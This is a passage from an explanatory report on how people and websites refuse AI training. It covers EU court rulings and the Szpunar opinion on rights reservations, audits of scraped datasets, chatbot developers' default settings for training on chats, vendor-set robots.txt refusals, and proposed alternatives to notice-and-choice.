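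The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION in September 2024 because a separate exception for scientific research covered the copying. The court also remarked in passing that a statement in ordinary language may be machine-readable. The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais, whom Lawenda quotes, called this view "contrary to Recital 18", the part of the directive's preamble that deals with reservations.

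The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but was more cautious about reservations written in ordinary language. It called the question disputed and said that the law does not prescribe a particular technology. It mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. The court accepted that the agency's reservation could count as the photographer's own. This helps rightholders who publish through others, though Lawenda notes that the ruling leaves open whether a setting chosen by a web platform counts as its customer's decision.

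Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a hearing on 3 September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported. It is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

The District Court of Amsterdam took a stricter view in October 2024, in a case that DPG Media and other publishers brought against a news monitoring service. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the court read Recital 18 as requiring rights reservations for anything published online to be in a machine-readable form, such as metadata or tags. The publishers' robots.txt file excluded only certain AI crawlers, which the court found insufficient.

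On that reasoning, the first two groups in the sample file above might not reserve any rights against a company whose crawler they do not name. The Content-Signal line might be more effective because it addresses everyone else, but Cloudflare introduced it after the Amsterdam ruling, so the court could not have considered it.

National laws add to the uncertainty. Lawenda compares five of them. German law recognises an online reservation only if it is machine-readable, and Polish law also requires metadata. Slovak law does not require a particular form, although courts must read it in line with the EU directive.

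The argument for accepting refusals written in ordinary language has grown stronger as AI has improved, since a developer whose model can summarise a contract would struggle to argue that its software cannot read "no AI training". But a crawler would also have to find the right page on millions of sites and work out which works the refusal covers.

People refuse AI training in many forms. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs drawn from Common Crawl. From English-language subsets, they estimated that about 122 million samples in the full dataset carry some sign of a copyright notice. Most of these notices were in the image file's metadata, and others were in captions or in the picture itself. Few samples had notices in more than one of these places, so a developer who checked only one would miss most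 of the notices in the other two.

The team also labelled 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106 (about 11%). Of the samples from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibited scraping. A crawler that checks only robots.txt would miss both the watermarks and the terms.

These figures measure refusals of AI training only indirectly. A copyright notice asserts ownership of the image and may not mention training, while a ban on scraping may be older than generative AI. The audit was also limited to United States law, where the EU's reservation rule does not apply. It does show how much information about owners' wishes is lost during collection. CommonPool's makers took the address of each image without considering the page where it appeared, and they released only links and captions. Everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images again and would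 have to check each site's terms themselves.

### *Like Company v Google*

The EU's highest court may soon give some guidance. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over Gemini, alleging that Google trained its models on the company's articles and reproduced them in answers. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

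Szpunar advises the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the training questions because he considers them hypothetical, according to the Court's press release *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). He says there is no evidence that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini. He also notes that press publishers' special right under EU law covers only the "online use" of their publications, which in his view does not include training.

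He nevertheless addresses them for completeness. He concludes that training does involve copying protected works, but that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he says developers must have lawful access, which rules out using obvious pirate sites or getting around technical barriers, and must respect rights reservations.

Szpunar accepts that a site can reserve its rights through robots.txt, as well as through Google-Extended, the name it can block in that file to keep its content out of Gemini. Even a clause in the site's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. This position is closer to the first Hamburg ruling than to the Amsterdam one, but reliability is a demanding test, and watermarks would probably fail it today. The best of the four detectors that Lee and colleagues tried on web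 images missed about 40% of the watermarks, and roughly half of its detections were wrong.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) does not bind the Court, whose judges have only begun to deliberate. Szpunar also warns that on the hypothetical questions he will "sometimes express a provisional view only". If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they may not address training at all.

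The case also shows that a refusal can be hard to enforce. Like Company's questions about training failed partly because nobody could show that its articles were in the training data. Szpunar points to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires developers to publish as a way to check whether they respect reservations. But a summary may not show whether a developer used one small publisher's pages.

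Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar, doubts that publishers are in a position to refuse. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) focuses on Szpunar's claim that his approach "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position" towards chatbot companies, which need news to answer questions about it. Yet Szpunar acknowledges that Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may suffer in search results. A publisher that disappears from search would lose readers, and the chatbot could still use other publishers' news. Schrepel adds that the opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined this market.

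The objection is strongest for chatbot answers, the part of the case that Szpunar considers relevant. It applies less directly to training, because a site can block Google-Extended without blocking Google's search crawler. But a developer training on billions of pages can easily do without any one site, so most publishers have little bargaining power over training either.

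## Do opt-outs give people a real choice, or repeat the failures of notice-and-choice?

Notice-and-choice protects people only if they see the notice, understand it, have an acceptable alternative and can later change their minds. Critics of AI training opt-outs argue that these conditions rarely hold, so a company can point to an agreement when the user never really made a decision. Rakova (2023), in *Engaging on Responsible AI terms*, wrote after the Zoom dispute that clicking "I agree" is "perhaps the most falsely given form of consent on the Internet". The law professors Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI*, think individual control over data would fail even with honest interfaces, because people readily give that control back.

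The best-known evidence that people cannot keep up with privacy notices is McDonald and Cranor's 2008 paper, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. They calculated that a policy from one of the 75 most popular websites would take about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, they estimated that the average American visited 1,462 sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours. (Rakova puts the figure at nearly 76 working days, but 244 hours is about 30 eight-hour days.) McDonald and Cranor valued the time at roughly $781 billion a year for the whole country.

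That estimate does not carry over directly to chatbots, because most people use only a few and could spare an hour for the policies if they knew which documents to read. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues had to analyse 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI, to work out what six US developers do with chats. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, and the only notice was in the interface of its Nova chatbot. Most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not to the subsidiary ones.

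The documents are also hard to understand. In many passages, a company says only that it "may" use data, and some settings do less than their names suggest. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, quote OpenAI's warning that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation. Even a careful reader cannot weigh the risk properly, because isolating the effect of one chat on a model is practically impossible.

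The criticism is weaker on alternatives, because several chatbots let people refuse training and keep using the service. King and colleagues also mention Apple, which does not train on user data, and models that people can run on their own computers. People have much less choice when somebody else picks the service, as when a patient has a video appointment.

AI training makes the failures of notice-and-choice worse for people who change their minds. Leaving a mailing list stops the mail, but opting out of training after a year only keeps a person's data out of future models.

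Chats also contain other people's data. A user who asks a chatbot about a friend's illness may reveal the diagnosis and how the friend caught the disease, and the friend has no notice to read and no setting to change. Solove and Hartzog argue that control over one's own data gives little protection when companies use AI, because a system judges one person from patterns in data about millions of others. The problem is even worse for web pages. *The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) argues that scraping makes both opt-in and opt-out rights meaningless, since people rarely know who has copied their data.

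### What chatbot developers do by default

King and colleagues studied policies from May 2025 and accounted for a later change at Anthropic. They concluded that all six developers train on consumers' chats by default, although for Amazon they inferred this from the notice in Nova.

| Developer | Way to refuse training | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None stated | No limit |
| Anthropic | Yes | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
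| Google | Yes, but hard to find | 18 months by default |
| Meta | None clearly stated | No limit |
| Microsoft | Yes | Limited |
| OpenAI | Yes | No limit |

Every developer also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. King and colleagues list an opt-out for Google in their summary but write elsewhere that the company offers no clear route to one. Mireshghallah and Li describe a route through Google's account activity page, where users have to find the Gemini controls among those for dozens of other services.

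Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on organisations' data unless they explicitly opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, and it suggests that developers can do without a customer's chats when the customer has the bargaining power to withhold them.

These policies change often, though X still uses an opt-out for Grok. The number of settings has also grown. In October 2026, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues collected the documented controls of 30 AI products from 18 companies in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. They sorted the controls into 32 candidate types but did not test whether they work.

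### Anthropic's new terms in 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, was the last of the six to train on consumers' chats by default. Its earlier policy allowed training only if users explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, announced new terms for the free and paid consumer plans, including coding sessions on those plans. Business, government and education customers kept their existing terms.

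Existing users saw the change in a pop-up window. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a note from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller "Help improve Claude" switch that was already on. Users could click "Not now" until 28 September, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, they had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

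Users who allow training also let Anthropic keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. The company says it will not use deleted chats for future training. The new terms cover only new or resumed chats, but for resumed chats they apparently include messages the user wrote while the old promise still applied.

Anthropic describes this as a "choice to allow" training, with some justification. Existing users had to click something before the new terms applied to them, so the company did not treat silence as agreement. Critics object that Anthropic can use the chats of anyone who clicks "Accept" without touching the switch. Wheeler (2025), writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, therefore recorded the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

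The critics' description seems more accurate, since under a real opt-in a person who accepts the terms and does nothing else stays out of training. But the terms are used inconsistently. Mireshghallah and Li use "default opt-in setting" to mean that the company has opted the user in. King and colleagues describe Anthropic's change correctly in their main text but swap "opt-in" and "opt-out" in a footnote.

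The more serious problem is that the screen combined the choice about training with the terms, which users had to accept to keep using Claude. A separate screen for the training choice, with its own button and nothing preselected, would have come much closer to the consent that the FTC required of 1Health.

Knowing how many people left the AI training setting on would help. Researchers can measure how defaults affect websites' choices, because websites publish their settings in files that anyone can read.

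### Who sets the refusals on websites?

Earlier measurements counted refusals but did not identify who wrote them. Longpre and colleagues (2024), whose results Lawenda cites, audited the domains in three AI training datasets. They found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample.

Lawenda's study covers 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany as of October 2026. Most site owners use a robots.txt file generated by the software of a hosting company or shop platform. Lawenda compared each file that refused AI training with these vendors' templates. A match indicates that a vendor's software wrote the refusal, and other evidence, such as help pages, shows whether the software adds the refusal by default.

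Few sites refuse, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia. Vendor defaults account for 78% of the refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals come from one shop platform, Shoptet. Without Shoptet, the Czech rate would be 0.84%.

| Vendor | Setting | Share of its sites that refuse |
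|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

These vendors have different kinds of customers, so the default may not explain the whole gap. But Shoptet's recent history strongly suggests that the default is the main cause. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the refusal appeared on 23 between early August and mid-September 2026. That fits a single software update much better than thousands of merchants making the same decision at once.

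Lawenda calls the result delegated consent, a consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. The robots.txt file looks the same whether a Shoptet merchant welcomes the refusal, doesn't know about it, or wants AI models to learn about the shop's products.

The absence of a refusal is just as hard to interpret. Some owners have never heard of robots.txt, and some fear that a refusal would make their sites harder for AI search services to find. Others block crawlers in their network, which doesn't show up in the files Lawenda collected. Sites on a list of the most popular websites are 3.6 to 13 times as likely as the rest to have a refusal, perhaps because their owners have staff who know how to add one, or because they have more to lose. The refusal rates therefore don't show that 99% of German owners agree to training, or that Czech owners object more than five times as often.

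The study's lists of sites came from Common Crawl, so they largely miss sites that block its crawler. Lawenda measured the effect for one country, using a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. In that sample, 4.30% of reachable sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list, and vendor defaults accounted for 30% of refusals, compared with 71% on the list. The other four countries can't be checked this way because their registries do not publish their lists, but the 15% to 78% range for vendor defaults is probably too high. However, Lawenda's validation suggests that software generated 43% of the files classed as individual, which would mean that few owners write a refusal themselves. Lawenda did not ask any owners what they wanted.

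### Replies to the critics

Developers can reply that opt-in would leave them with too little data, or with data from an unusual group of people. King and colleagues quote Microsoft's argument that more varied conversations help its Copilot chatbot handle regional languages and cultural references. The figures on websites give the developers' reply some support. If people opt in as rarely as they opt out, developers would get chats mainly from the few users who explore their settings. An opt-in rule would also exclude many people who would not have minded their chats being used.

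It is unclear how much developers need consumer chats to improve their models. Anthropic kept up with the leading developers while it still required users to opt in, and Google's 2025 policies allowed training on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in. King and colleagues object that developers advertise the benefits of training on chats without mentioning the risks. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusal look selfish. Developers could strengthen their case by publishing how much worse their models become without consumer chats.

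A second reply is that defaults can protect people. Shoptet refuses training by default, which protects merchants who would never have looked for the setting, and business customers also benefit from a protective default. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all defaults, but it does not justify a developer choosing the default that serves its own interests.

Public protest is another reason to doubt the bleakest view of notice-and-choice, because one careful reader can alert millions of people. Zoom made its first correction the day after a technology site reported on its terms, according to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback*, and Adobe and Meta also retreated. Specialists now watch for such changes, and Open Terms Archive recorded Anthropic's new policy within a day. Protest doesn't always work, however. *The Verge* and others criticised Anthropic's screen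 immediately, as *Anthropic users face a new choice* reports, but the company extended the deadline and otherwise kept its new terms.

### Would other arrangements work better?

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in consent for training on chats. This would stop companies from treating inattention as permission, which is the clearest fault of the present system. The rule would also have to specify the design of the consent screen, or companies could comply with a large button and a switch already turned on. Solove and Hartzog doubt that even a strict rule would achieve much, because companies would tempt people to opt in. An opt-in rule also would not help a friend whose illness a user mentions in a chat.

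Another idea is to let people set one signal that applies to every service. Kochar and colleagues describe two earlier attempts on the web. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let sites state their practices in a form that browsers could read, and Do Not Track let browsers tell sites not to follow their users. Neither had legal force, and both failed. Global Privacy Control has done better because California requires companies to honour it. Compliance is improving slowly, and every browser must include the signal from 2027.

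But that signal covers the sale and sharing of personal data. A developer that trains its model on its own users' chats may be doing neither, so lawmakers would probably have to extend the rule. AI agents add a technical difficulty. A browser can attach the signal to every request it sends, but an agent that books a trip may pass the traveller's details to other agents the traveller has never heard of. And if browser makers switched the signal on for everyone, developers could object that it reflected the browser maker's wishes, not the users', which is also the problem with Shoptet's refusals.

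Rakova would let users negotiate their terms, with help from an independent tool. She accepts that this would slow people down and hopes the effort would build trust. Unless the tool did nearly all the negotiating, it would also take more time, which McDonald and Cranor showed people do not have.

Under collective licensing, an organisation would negotiate a price with developers on behalf of many rightholders and share out the money. Individual deals have a poor record. McDonald and Cranor describe an old proposal to pay people for their personal data, which came to nothing, perhaps because advertisers would pay only about a penny for a name and IP address and few people would sell their contact details at that price. A collective has more bargaining power, as the Norwegian publishers showed against Meta. Collective licensing suits news archives and picture libraries, whose owners are easy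 to identify, but not private chats, because paying for a conversation does not remove the need to keep it confidential. Members who object to training at any price would still need a way to opt out.

Solove and Hartzog would rather limit what companies may do, whatever people have agreed to. They propose duties like those of a trustee, which would bar a company from acting against the interests of the people who trust it with their data. Kochar and colleagues would allow only the data that a user's task requires, with exceptions for consent that is demonstrably informed. As a modest first step, King and colleagues suggest filtering personal details out of chats before training. Of the six companies, only Microsoft had policies that described removing specific details, such as names and phone numbers.

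Such limits are the most promising way to protect people who appear in other people's chats, because they do not depend on anyone reading or clicking anything, but they are also the hardest to write. Companies tend to define their purposes broadly, and a phrase such as "improving services" could easily cover training. A complete ban on scraping would damage web search, research and journalism, so in *The Great Scrape* Solove and Hartzog propose a public-interest test instead. Somebody would have to apply it, and they doubt that the FTC has the political strength to take on the large developers. Limits on harmful uses would also do little for an illustrator who does not want to contribute to an AI model, so people would still need a right to refuse.
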